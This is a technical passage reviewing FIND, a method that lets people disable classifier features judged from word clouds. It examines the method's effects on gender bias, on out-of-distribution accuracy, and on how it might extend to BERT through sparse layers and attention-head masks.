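Better word clouds and more careful readers are not enough to solve the problem of features that mix useful and harmful patterns. In a FIND classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses, some clouds contained phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers correctly linked these features to an occupation, so the features stayed enabled and the classifier kept whatever they had learned about gender. In the abusive-language experiment, where many features had the same problem, gender bias increased after the repair.

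Disabling a mixed feature can greatly reduce accuracy, as happened when rank A features were disabled, but keeping it preserves the shortcut. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest combining FIND with training methods that encourage each feature to capture a separate aspect of the text. Without such a method, developers have to decide how much accuracy they would give up to weaken the shortcut. They can measure the trade-off by testing the classifier with and without the feature, if they have labelled texts on which the shortcut fails.

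### How often people recognise a feature's pattern

Later studies have measured parts of this skill, mostly with SAE features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an odd-one-out test on features from a small language model. A judge saw five short passages with some words highlighted. Four passages activated the feature with similar strength, and one did not activate it. A judge who guessed at random would pick the odd one out 20% of the time.

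People found it 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, while one in seven scored below 30%, close to guessing. The judges were the researchers, so crowd workers might do worse.

FIND also requires people to judge whether a pattern is relevant to the task, not only to recognise it. A feature that responds to posters' names would probably be easy in the odd-one-out test, but a judge could pass without considering whether names are relevant to religion. Of the studies described here, only FIND's ranking experiment connects people's judgments of features to how well a classifier performs without them.

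Other studies have asked people how clear a feature seems, which is easier to measure but less informative. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers rated random SAE features at 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and random neurons at 32.6. Such ratings warrant caution because the random combinations of BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined also looked meaningful.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters examined the 20 strongest examples for each feature. According to the paper, they were probably sometimes too confident about polysemantic features and sometimes missed abstract patterns. In FIND, overconfidence could lead workers to leave a harmful feature on, while missing a pattern could lead them to answer "it could be either" and switch off a useful one.

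More context might help with some of these errors. Kerrigan and colleagues had five PhD students explore the news classifier for 30 minutes each, and the students often asked to see the whole article instead of a few words around the strongest activation. Without it, they sometimes could not tell what a feature represented, or which was wrong, the classifier or the human label. A snippet copied into the tool's test box also did not always activate the feature as it had in the article, because in a transformer, unlike a CNN, words outside the snippet can change the activation.

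## Does disabling features reduce gender bias?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers by disabling features. This reduced the bias in a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from nurses, but made it worse in a detector of abusive tweets until they changed the rule for choosing features. In both cases, crowd workers first judged the features from word clouds, and a single annotator then reviewed the same clouds under a stricter rule.

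### Biographies of surgeons and nurses

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses a dataset of 397,340 short English biographies collected from a public archive of web pages. Each opens with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers used the occupation in that sentence as the label, removed the sentence, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns.

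Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A simple classifier that chose among 28 occupations correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women among surgeons than the data contained.

Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed these gaps and hardly changed accuracy, but some large gaps remained. Classifiers could still correctly predict a person's gender from the edited biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because words like "husband" and "women" remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible.

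For FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built a smaller set with the same code, containing only surgeons and nurses. It had 3,832 biographies for training and 1,278 for testing. (Other researchers later used Bias in Bios to test sparse autoencoders.)

### Measuring bias with FPED and FNED

The FIND experiment measures bias by comparing error rates between texts that mention men and texts that mention women. In the biographies, "nurse" is the positive class. A false positive is therefore a surgeon whom the classifier labels a nurse, and a false negative is a nurse whom it labels a surgeon. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of surgeons labelled nurses, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of nurses labelled surgeons. The false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED) are

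FPED = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

FNED = |FNR − FNR_male| + |FNR − FNR_female|

Here FPR and FNR without a subscript cover all the test texts. Lower values mean less bias.

Suppose a test set contains 500 male and 100 female surgeons, and the classifier labels 10 of the men and 20 of the women as nurses. The false positive rate is 30/600 = 0.05 overall, 0.02 for men and 0.20 for women, so

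FPED = |0.05 − 0.02| + |0.05 − 0.20| = 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18

This is also the difference between the women's rate and the men's rate. The two values are always equal when the overall rate lies between the group rates, which should be roughly true for biographies because nearly all of them contain gendered pronouns.

For tweets, FIND instead assigns texts to groups by keyword, using 19 male words such as "he" and "father" and 18 female words such as "she" and "mother". A tweet can belong to both groups, and many belong to neither. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of all harmless tweets, but 15% of those that mention men and 15% of those that mention women. FPED is then 0.20, although the detector treats men and women alike.

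FPED also depends on how often a classifier gives the positive label. If all its false positive rates double, FPED doubles too, even though the ratio between the groups' rates stays the same. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced measures that do not depend on the threshold for the positive label, but the FIND experiment did not use them.

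### What happened to the surgeons and nurses

Workers chose between "surgeon", "nurse" and "it could be either", and the usual majority rule determined which features stayed active. The scores are averages over three networks, with standard deviations.

| Version | Features disabled (of 30) | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 0.250 ± 0.02 | 0.338 ± 0.02 | 0.950 ± 0.00 |
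| crowd votes | 11.33 | 0.163 ± 0.01 | 0.149 ± 0.03 | 0.934 ± 0.01 |
| strict rule | 12 | 0.118 ± 0.00 | 0.085 ± 0.01 | 0.933 ± 0.01 |

Disabling features based on the crowd's votes cut FPED by about a third and FNED by more than half, but it raised the number of errors on the 1,278 test biographies from about 63 to about 83.

The mixed features described earlier, with phrases such as "his surgical expertise", stayed enabled after the vote. The researchers therefore asked one annotator to review all the clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word, even if the phrases were also about an occupation. Both bias scores fell again, significantly below those of the other two versions, and macro F1 barely changed.

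The strict rule disabled barely more features than the vote did, so the extra improvement probably came from choosing different features. However, the test set is small for this comparison. It contained roughly 700 surgeons, and only about 100 of them were women if the proportion matched the full collection. One changed prediction would then move the women's false positive rate by about one percentage point.

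### Abusive tweets

The second classifier was trained on the Waseem data, about 17,000 tweets that annotators had labelled sexist, racist or neither. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues counted sexist and racist tweets as abusive and the rest as not abusive.

These labels are imperfect. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) excludes the "neither" tweets from its tests because some of them are abusive without being sexist or racist, so a classifier trained on the Waseem data may learn that an ordinary insult is "not abusive".

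The data also contribute to gender bias. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) note that the compilers found sexist tweets by searching for terms such as "feminazi". Words for women are common in the sexist tweets, and there are too few harmless tweets about women to balance them. As a result, a classifier judged "You are a good woman" to be sexist. Park and colleagues also found that CNNs tended to have a higher FPED than a plain recurrent network. They suspect the cause is max-pooling, which is equally good at picking out informative and misleading phrases.

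FIND's crowd workers chose between "abusive", "non-abusive" and "it could be either". On the 3,382 test tweets, the repair backfired:

| Version | Features disabled (of 30) | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 0.232 ± 0.03 | 0.212 ± 0.02 | 0.783 ± 0.00 |
| crowd votes | 12 | 0.303 ± 0.02 | 0.220 ± 0.04 | 0.770 ± 0.00 |
| strict rule | 18 | 0.205 ± 0.03 | 0.184 ± 0.03 | 0.743 ± 0.02 |

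The rise in FNED is too small to be meaningful, but the rise in FPED is more than twice the spread between networks. The strict rule, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the "brutal" policy, lowered both scores by slightly less than 0.03 from their original values. That improvement is much less certain than the one for the biographies, because each drop was about the same size as the spread between networks, and neither score was significantly better than both other versions' scores.

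The researchers also ran the tweet classifiers on Wikitoxic, a set of 18,965 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using only comments on which all annotators had agreed. The original classifier was poor at finding abuse, with an F1 of 0.179 for abusive comments and 0.973 for the others. Disabling features based on the crowd's votes increased gender bias on this set too. The strict rule reduced FNED and lowered macro F1 by about 0.01, but it did not reduce FPED below the original 0.052.

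The FPED of 0.052 on Wikitoxic is considerable, even though it is lower than the 0.232 on tweets, because the classifier raised few false alarms on Wikitoxic overall. Its F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged at most about 5% of the harmless comments.

### Why the crowd's votes backfired

Many features of the tweet classifier also mixed gendered words with abusive ones, responding to phrases such as "these girls are terrible". Workers correctly judged these phrases to be abusive, so the features stayed active.

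This explains why the bias did not fall, but not why it rose. Retraining on the same biased tweets may have contributed to the rise by giving the remaining gendered features more weight.

The votes may also have led FIND to disable more features that indicated harmless tweets than features that indicated abuse. Surgeons and nurses each have their own vocabulary, but harmless tweets can be about anything, so a worker who sees a word cloud of everyday phrases could reasonably answer "it could be either". FIND would then disable a feature that had helped the classifier recognise harmless tweets. This is a guess, because Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not report how many of the disabled features supported each class.

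The published scores fit the guess fairly well. After the vote, accuracy on the test tweets fell from 0.821 to 0.808, or about 44 more errors, and F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.671. These figures imply that the classifier caught about 13 more abusive tweets and wrongly flagged about 57 more harmless ones. If 32% of the test tweets were abusive, as in the whole collection, the overall false positive rate rose from about 7% to about 10%.

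That is an increase of roughly a third, and FPED rose by nearly as much (31%). So the classifier may have become quicker to flag tweets in general, rather than more sensitive to gender. That would raise FPED even if the ratio between the groups' error rates stayed the same. Women whose harmless tweets it flagged would be no better off, but raising the threshold for calling a tweet abusive might undo much of the damage without disabling more features.

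Under the strict rule, by the same arithmetic, the classifier instead missed nearly 90 more of the roughly 1,080 abusive tweets than the original did, and raised only about 15 more false alarms. This is unsurprising, since sexist tweets are usually about women. A phrase about "girls" can be part of what makes a tweet sexist, so disabling the feature removes real evidence along with the bias. In a biography, by contrast, "she" is no reason to call someone a nurse, and plenty of other words reveal the job.

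### The rule mattered as much as the judges

More careful workers would not have solved the problem, because workers in FIND had to say which class a word cloud was relevant to, and "surgeon" is a sensible answer for "his surgical expertise".

The instructions may even have made such features more likely to survive. The researchers worried that workers would apply their own stereotypes, so workers were firmly told not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. A worker following this instruction ignores "his", sees "surgical expertise" and votes for "surgeon". The instruction guards against workers who link "his" to surgeons, but it does not require unbiased workers to reject the feature.

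Under the strict rule, annotators instead checked whether the prominent phrases contained a gendered word. This takes much less judgment, and a program could probably do most of it with the lists of male and female words the researchers already used to compute FPED. But someone has to suspect gender bias before telling an annotator to look for gendered words, so using this rule loses FIND's advantage of needing no diagnosis in advance.

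The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of who applied it, because ten crowd workers voted under the first rule and one annotator applied the second. The researchers also introduced the strict rule only after seeing the results of the crowd's votes, and reported its results on the same test sets. A fairer comparison would have given both rules to the same people and tested the better one on new texts.

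### Missing comparisons

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not report results for disabling 12 random features and retraining the last layer. Doing so might also have produced some of the improvement on the biographies, since 12 random features would probably include a few gendered ones. The strict rule disabled almost the same number of features and got better results, which suggests that the choice of features matters but doesn't show how much better the crowd's choice was than chance. On the tweets, a random baseline would help to show whether the workers' choices caused the rise in FPED or disabling any 12 features would have raised it.

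The experiment also lacks a comparison with simpler remedies. For the biographies, the obvious one is to delete names and pronouns before training, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found to reduce bias with little loss of performance. For the tweets, it is to add copies of the training texts with the genders swapped. When Park and colleagues did this with a larger CNN, FPED fell from 0.263 to 0.104 and FNED from 0.305 to 0.164. AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks abusive texts above harmless ones, fell only from 0.906 to 0.898.

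These reductions are much larger than FIND's on the Waseem data, but the figures are not directly comparable. Park and colleagues trained on sexist tweets without the racist ones and measured bias on 1,152 artificial sentences. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in a gendered word, such as "man" and "woman", so any difference in the classifier's output within a pair had to come from that word. Park and colleagues argue that test tweets from the original collection cannot reveal gender bias because they are skewed in the same way as the training tweets.

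Anyone can calculate error rates for real tweets that mention women, but those tweets differ from tweets about men in many ways besides gender, and the false positive equality difference (FPED) on them mixes all of these differences together. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem by removing first names from their test biographies, swapping the other gendered words and counting how many predictions changed. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. Making the same count before and after FIND's repairs would have directly measured how much the classifiers still relied on those words.

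## Does disabling features help on text unlike the training data?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested disabling features on two tasks with text unlike the training data. It helped considerably when classifiers trained on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity had to label religious web pages, but only slightly when classifiers trained on clothing reviews had to label reviews of music, mixed products and restaurants. Crowd workers judged the word clouds under the same majority rule as in the gender experiments, and this time the researchers kept the rule throughout.

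### From newsgroup posts to web pages

The researchers trained the classifiers on 863 newsgroup posts and tested them on 717 other posts from the same collection and on 1,819 of the web pages gathered for the LIME study. Based on the workers' votes, they disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features.

| Score | Newsgroup posts, before | Newsgroup posts, after | Web pages, before | Web pages, after |
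|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for Atheism | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.567 | about 0.72 |
| Macro F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

On the newsgroup posts, the repaired classifiers made about 18 more errors out of 717. On the web pages, macro F1 rose by 0.068, far more than the 0.01 spread among the three original networks.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues attribute the gain to disabling features that detect posters' names, such as Keith. These names were prominent in the word clouds for Atheism but don't help classify the web pages. With the name features off, the classifiers had to rely on features that detect words like "atheists" and "science".

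Other kinds of classifier learn similar accidental patterns from these newsgroups. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which scored 92.4% on the same two classes. The forest gave one post a 0.58 probability of being about atheism, and deleting the word "Posting" lowered that to 0.43. The documentation of ELI5, a software library for explaining classifiers, shows a newsgroup classifier that had memorised parts of email addresses.

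The original classifiers' main problem was probably atheist web pages that lacked the expected names, rather than Christian pages whose authors happened to be called Keith. Their F1 of 0.567 for Atheism and macro F1 of 0.731 imply that they recognised only about 41% of the atheist pages but mislabelled just 3% or 4% of the Christian ones. After the repair, they recognised about 58% of the atheist pages and did about as well as before on the Christian ones. These estimates assume that the two classes are of similar size and that macro F1 is calculated with the formula FIND seems to use.

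An invented example shows how missing names can cause errors. Take the earlier three-feature classifier, with weights for Atheism of 1.2 for names, 0.8 for atheist words and −0.6 for church words, and the opposite weights for Christianity. Suppose that training has also given it constants of −0.5 for Atheism and 0.5 for Christianity, because most atheist posts contain a telltale name and a post without one is probably Christian. An atheist organisation's page has no such names and a value of 0.5 for atheist words. Its scores are

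Atheism: 0.8·0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1

Christianity: −0.8·0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1

P(Atheism) is about 0.45, so the classifier labels the page Christian. Disabling the name feature does not change this, since the feature's value was already zero. But when the developers retrain the last layer without the name feature, the layer has to rely more on the atheist words. If the weight on those words rises to 1.4 and the constants shrink to −0.2 and 0.2, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and P(Atheism) rises to about 0.73.

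In a real CNN, max-pooling would output a weak match rather than exactly zero, so disabling the feature would have a small effect by itself. Even so, much of the gain on the web pages may have come from retraining the last layer while the name features were disabled.

### From clothing reviews to music and mixed reviews

For the second task, the classifiers learned to tell positive from negative reviews using 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. These reviews have no shortcuts as obvious as the posters' names, and the workers' votes led to only six features being disabled. One responded to phrases of the form "my … year old", which often occur in positive reviews such as "my 3 year old son loves this", although a child's age is no reason to think that the buyer was satisfied.

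| Test reviews | Number | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Macro F1, before | Macro F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon clothing | 10,000 | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Amazon music | 8,302 | 0.687 | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Amazon, mixed products | 100,000 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The researchers also tested on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the original classifiers had a macro F1 of 0.789. They report that the average over the three out-of-distribution sets rose.

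The gains in macro F1 on music and mixed reviews were statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers used an approximate randomisation test, which swaps the two classifiers' answers on randomly chosen texts and recalculates the difference between their scores. It repeats this 1,000 times to count how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. With 100,000 reviews, such a test can detect very small differences, so the gain on mixed reviews is probably real but not necessarily important. The test also doesn't show whether three newly trained networks, or a new group of workers, would produce the same gain.

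The gain on music reviews came entirely from negative reviews, whose F1 rose from 0.640 to 0.668, while F1 for positive reviews stayed at 0.722. If the test set had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which would fit these figures, the repaired classifiers recognised about 61% of the negative reviews, up from 56%, but about 79% of the positive ones, down from 81%. Mixed reviews show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On clothing reviews, the classifiers became slightly worse at recognising positive reviews and no better at recognising negative ones.

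The repair therefore seems to have made the classifiers more likely to label any review negative, as expected after removing features like "my … year old" that count as praise. This helped on music because the original classifiers labeled too many music reviews positive. Raising the threshold for a positive label might have had much the same effect without requiring anyone to inspect word clouds.

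### Why one gain was so much larger

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explain that most features of the clothing classifiers were already relevant, so there was less to repair. The scores are consistent with this. Before the repair, the newsgroup classifiers scored 0.122 lower on the web pages than on newsgroup posts, and the repair recovered more than half of that gap. The clothing classifiers scored 0.167 lower on music than on clothing, and the repair recovered about 4% of that gap.

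The rest of the gap on music is probably there because the classifier lacks features that are useful for music. A clothing classifier may have a feature for phrases like "fits perfectly", which is good evidence about a shirt but has little to do with an album, and it has had little chance to learn how people praise a singer. FIND can remove misleading features, but it keeps the filters frozen, so it cannot add the missing ones. Developers would need training texts about music to do that.

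The number of disabled features is only a rough guide to the likely gain. Workers also reject features that are just vague, and disabling those may not help. A shortcut with a small weight does little harm, and one that still works on the new texts may even help. For example, phrases like "my 3 year old" probably still appear in positive reviews of toys, which may be among the mixed products. The two tasks also differ in subject and amount of training data, so the link between shortcuts and gains is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

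### Could retraining or a smaller model explain the gains?

Unlike the originals, the repaired classifiers lack the features that workers rejected, have fewer features overall, and have had extra training on their last layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared only the originals with the fully repaired versions, so their results cannot separate the effects of these three differences. As in the gender experiments, they did not test a version with randomly chosen features disabled, or one with all 30 features and a retrained last layer.

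Extra training alone is an unlikely explanation for the gain on the web pages. As long as the name features are active, training on the newsgroup posts favors last-layer weights that use them. More training on those posts should also maintain or improve the score on similar posts, but that score fell.

Still, training only the last layer can favour different cues from training the whole network. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, compares fine-tuned classifiers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal values of a fixed network. A cue's influence on one type was only weakly related to its influence on the other. FIND's retrained last layer resembles a probe, so retraining could change how much the classifier relies on each cue even if no features are disabled. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to small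 CNNs.

Extra training could more plausibly explain the small gains on music and mixed reviews. Those gains look like the result of a shift towards predicting "negative", which changing the two constants in the last layer is enough to cause. On the web pages, a shift towards "Atheism" would have made the classifier mislabel more Christian pages, but the estimates above show no sign of that.

Having fewer features probably explains little in either task. Smaller models often overfit less, meaning they adapt less to accidents of their training data. But disabling 14 features leaves nearly all of the classifier's weights in place, because most are in the filters. The last layer goes from 60 weights to about 31, and 863 posts should be enough to fit either number. Disabling features at random would also remove good features as often as bad ones, so on average it should not make the classifiers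 rely less on names.

The earlier ranking experiment offers some further support, since the workers' ratings mattered even between versions of equal size. But it used only text similar to the training data. Nobody has shown that the workers' choices beat random ones on the web pages, though it seems likely.

### Deleting words instead of features

In the 2016 LIME study, Ribeiro and colleagues used the same religion task and removed suspect words from the training texts by hand. This raised their support vector machine's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the web pages and lowered it by 5.4 on newsgroup posts. By the same estimates as before, the accuracy of FIND's classifiers rose from roughly 70% to 78% on the web pages and fell by 2.5 points on newsgroup posts.

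These figures don't show which method is better. The support vector machine could use the message headers, which FIND's CNNs weren't given. It also had much more room to improve on the web pages, where FIND's unrepaired CNNs were already about as accurate as the cleaned support vector machine. The CNNs began with pretrained word vectors, which may help with words that are rare in the newsgroup posts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list reliable comparison between papers as an open problem in this field. A fair test would apply both kinds of feedback to the same classifier.

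The LIME study provides better evidence about whether judges agree. Ten crowd workers each cleaned the classifier in the first round, and five more workers then cleaned each resulting version in each of the next two rounds, producing 250 different classifiers. Of the roughly 200 words removed on average, at least half of the workers chose 174, and all of them chose 68. The classifiers also became more alike in accuracy with each round. People evidently agree on which words are irrelevant to religion, so it is plausible that they would also agree about a word cloud full of surnames.

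Deleting words also has the practical advantage that it can be repeated over several rounds. A classifier retrained on the cleaned texts may learn other shortcuts, which new explanations can reveal. FIND keeps the filters frozen, so each word cloud looks the same after the repair as before. A second round of votes could identify only features that had switched to supporting the other class.

### When the loss on familiar text is worth it

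Whether to accept the repair depends on how many of the texts the classifier will handle resemble the training data. Suppose that the repair costs l in accuracy on familiar texts and gains g on new ones, and that a share q of future texts are new. The repair pays off overall if

q·g > (1 − q)·l, which means q > l / (l + g)

For the newsgroup classifiers, l is 0.025 and g is roughly 0.08, so the repair is worthwhile if more than about a quarter of future texts resemble the web pages. For the clothing classifiers, l is 0.006, and the repair is worthwhile if music reviews make up more than about 38% of future texts, or if mixed reviews make up more than about 55%. These last two percentages are rough because they come from very small differences.

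The calculation may overstate how much accuracy the newsgroup classifiers lost, because some of that accuracy would have lasted only while the same people kept posting.

Developers often have no labelled texts of the new kind. If they could test only on newsgroup posts, they would see the drop in performance there but not the gain on web pages, and might well re-enable the features. A few hundred labelled web pages would probably be enough to detect a gain of eight percentage points, but detecting a gain of half a point, as on the mixed reviews, would take thousands of labelled texts.

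## How can people inspect the features of a transformer?

FIND is harder to apply to a transformer because there are far more features to inspect and a single feature often responds to several unrelated patterns. BERT-base has 768 features, while FIND's CNNs had 30. BERT's features can also be negative, so each one needs two word clouds, as in the LSTM. At ten answers per cloud, one classifier would require 15,360 answers, compared with 300 for a CNN.

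### A feature that is wrong to keep and wrong to disable

Hiring more workers would help with the number of features, but polysemantic features would still be a problem. In an invented example, a BERT classifier of restaurant reviews has a feature that responds both to complaints about food and to the word "Leeds", because the training data contained many bad reviews of one restaurant there. The classifier adds up the evidence for "negative" and chooses that label if the total is above zero.

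| Review | Correct label | Evidence from this feature | Evidence from all others | Label with the feature | Label without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fish was cold, but the staff were kind" | negative | 2 | −1 | negative | positive |
| "Kind staff at the new place in Leeds" | positive | 2 | −1 | negative | positive |

The classifier mislabels the second review if the feature is kept and the first if it is disabled. Retraining the last layer won't help if the other features also have the same values in both reviews, because the layer then receives identical numbers and must give both the same label, whatever its weights. The classifier would need two separate features, which a mask cannot create from one.

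### A last layer with only a few features

The main early way around the first obstacle was to make the classifier use fewer features. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) kept the feature extractor of a trained network and replaced its last layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. People then need to inspect only the features that have nonzero weights.

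They first rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that the weights are comparable. For two classes, they then look for the weights w and constant b that minimise

loss(w, b) + λ·[α·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) + (1 − α)/2·(w₁² + … + w_d²)]

The loss measures how badly the layer fits the training labels. The rest is the elastic net penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how the penalty is split between the weights' absolute values and their squares.

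The absolute values produce the zeros. After each training step, the method moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0. A feature therefore keeps a weight only if it improves the fit enough to offset this pull. Because of the squares, closely related features tend to enter the layer together. This helps with inspection, since a second feature that responds to names is less likely to be left out because the first is already included.

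Wong and colleagues fitted 100 layers, each with a different value of λ, ranging from a value high enough to make every weight zero down to a thousandth of that value. They held out 10% of the training data and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on the held-out data was within 5% of the best.

The text experiments used BERT classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for several kinds of offensive Wikipedia comment. An accurate detector of toxic comments needed fewer than ten features per class. Even with two word clouds for each of ten features, the crowd would need to give only 200 answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50. "Top five" means that the layer could use only the five features with the largest weights, though the sparse layer kept a different number.

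| Task | Full layer | Full layer, top five | Sparse layer | Sparse layer, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| obscene comments | 80.4 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
| insults | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

With the sparse layer, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on sentiment and toxic comments and by three on obscene comments, but rose by four on insults. Some losses were larger. For example, a second comment classifier's accuracy at detecting threats fell from 77.5% to 69.0%.

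On sentiment, disabling the five most heavily weighted features of an ordinary BERT classifier would have achieved almost nothing, so inspecting only those features to save work would have been of little use (see the top-five columns). On their own, the five features did little better than guessing, and the full layer was still 91.3% accurate without them. The sparse layer's accuracy fell to 50.9% without its own top five, so people's decisions about those features would make a real difference.

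### Word clouds for BERT

BERT has no max-pooling to show which words produced a feature's value, so Wong and colleagues used LIME to measure how deleting words changed a single feature rather than the prediction. They did this for every sentence in the validation set and averaged each word's score over the sentences that contained it. The 30 words with the highest averages formed the feature's word cloud.

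These clouds differ from FIND's, and they could mislead people. Like FIND's clouds for the LSTM, they show single words, so they split up phrases such as "not good". Averaging also hides cases where a word activates the feature in one context but not another. The published procedure sets no minimum count, so a word that occurs once can appear in large type based on a single noisy estimate.

Even so, the word clouds for the sparse layer looked sensible. Its three most important features for positive sentiment responded to positive words, whereas the second most important feature in the full layer responded to negative ones. Wong and colleagues also replaced a positive word in each review with one from the same feature's negative cloud, for example changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis". This changed the sparse classifier's label 73.1% of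 the time and the full classifier's 52.2% of the time. The test is fairly easy to pass, because "irritating" ought to make a review more negative whichever feature detects it.

Toxic-BERT, a public classifier of Wikipedia comments, was known to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. These words made up 27% of the word clouds for its toxicity features. Its developers had trained another version, Debiased-BERT, to remove this bias. In that version, the words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity but made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicate harmless comments.

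Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly. The label changed to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time, and 62.2% of the time with the original last layer, so the sparse layer was not the only cause of the fault. In the three printed examples, the toxicity score fell only from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, so a changed label did not always mean a large change in score. But the word clouds had revealed a bias in the opposite direction from the one the developers had tried to remove, and FIND is meant to find such unsuspected faults.

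The user study in the same paper used images, not text. Crowd workers saw pictures of five features that an image classifier used to recognise an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and picked which of three photographs the classifier would match most strongly to that class. Over 1,000 tasks per version, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the full one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Wong and colleagues also found that setting a single feature to zero would correct over 30% of the sparse image classifier's errors. They chose that feature separately for each image, knowing the right answer, so this is not evidence that people could choose features to disable permanently. In the text classifiers, they removed features only by the size of their weights, and did not test removing features that people had chosen from word clouds.

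### Does a clear pattern mean anything?

A sparse layer reduces the number of word clouds to inspect, but people still have to trust the clouds. The earlier finding that BERT neurons seem to detect one thing in Quora questions and another in novels is a serious objection to the whole approach. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" and trace it to three causes.

Each text collection covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could identify from BERT's vectors which of the four collections a sentence came from, so the vectors of the sentences that most activate a neuron lie in different regions of vector space for each collection.

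Another reason for the illusion is that BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The ten sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore often close neighbours that share a theme, even if the direction itself has no consistent meaning. In support of this, the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly were more like close neighbours when annotators had found a pattern in them than when they had not. Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the ten strongest sentences for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of questions.

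The third cause is the annotators. One of the six found an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, while another found 1.6. FIND's majority vote would reduce the influence of one person who sees many patterns, but ten people could still all see the same theme in ten neighbouring sentences.

In the same paper, researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. In any one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. This pattern held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce across all of them. Some neurons therefore do track something that carries over between kinds of text.

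This is only slightly encouraging for someone who wants to disable features. "She" was among the words that most often followed such a trend, doing so for 70 of BERT's 768 neurons. These trends in word frequency don't prove that the neurons detect gender, but they suggest that information about gender is spread over many neurons, most of which probably carry other information too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied BERT before any training on a specific task. Training it as a classifier could give its final features more consistent meanings, and the clear sentiment clouds from the sparse layer fit that idea. But those clouds came from a single collection, so the illusion is still possible. The "christianity" experiment is more convincing because it used the clouds to predict how the classifier would respond to altered comments and tested the prediction. Developers could do the same before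 disabling a feature, ideally with the kind of text the classifier will label.

### Disabling attention heads

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested disabling BERT's attention heads instead of its final features. BERT-base has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, so people would have less than a fifth as many units to judge. For each position in a text, a head gives every word a share of attention and passes on information from the words, mixed in those proportions.

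*Bias A-head?* (2023) gives the formula for a mask on the H heads of one layer:

output = [m₁·head₁, …, m_H·head_H]·W_O

The brackets mean that the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, and W_O is a matrix of learned weights. Setting m_j to zero removes head j. This resembles FIND's mask, which can disable a final feature and leave the other 767 unchanged. But heads come earlier in the network, so disabling one can change all 768 final features, including any that people have already approved.

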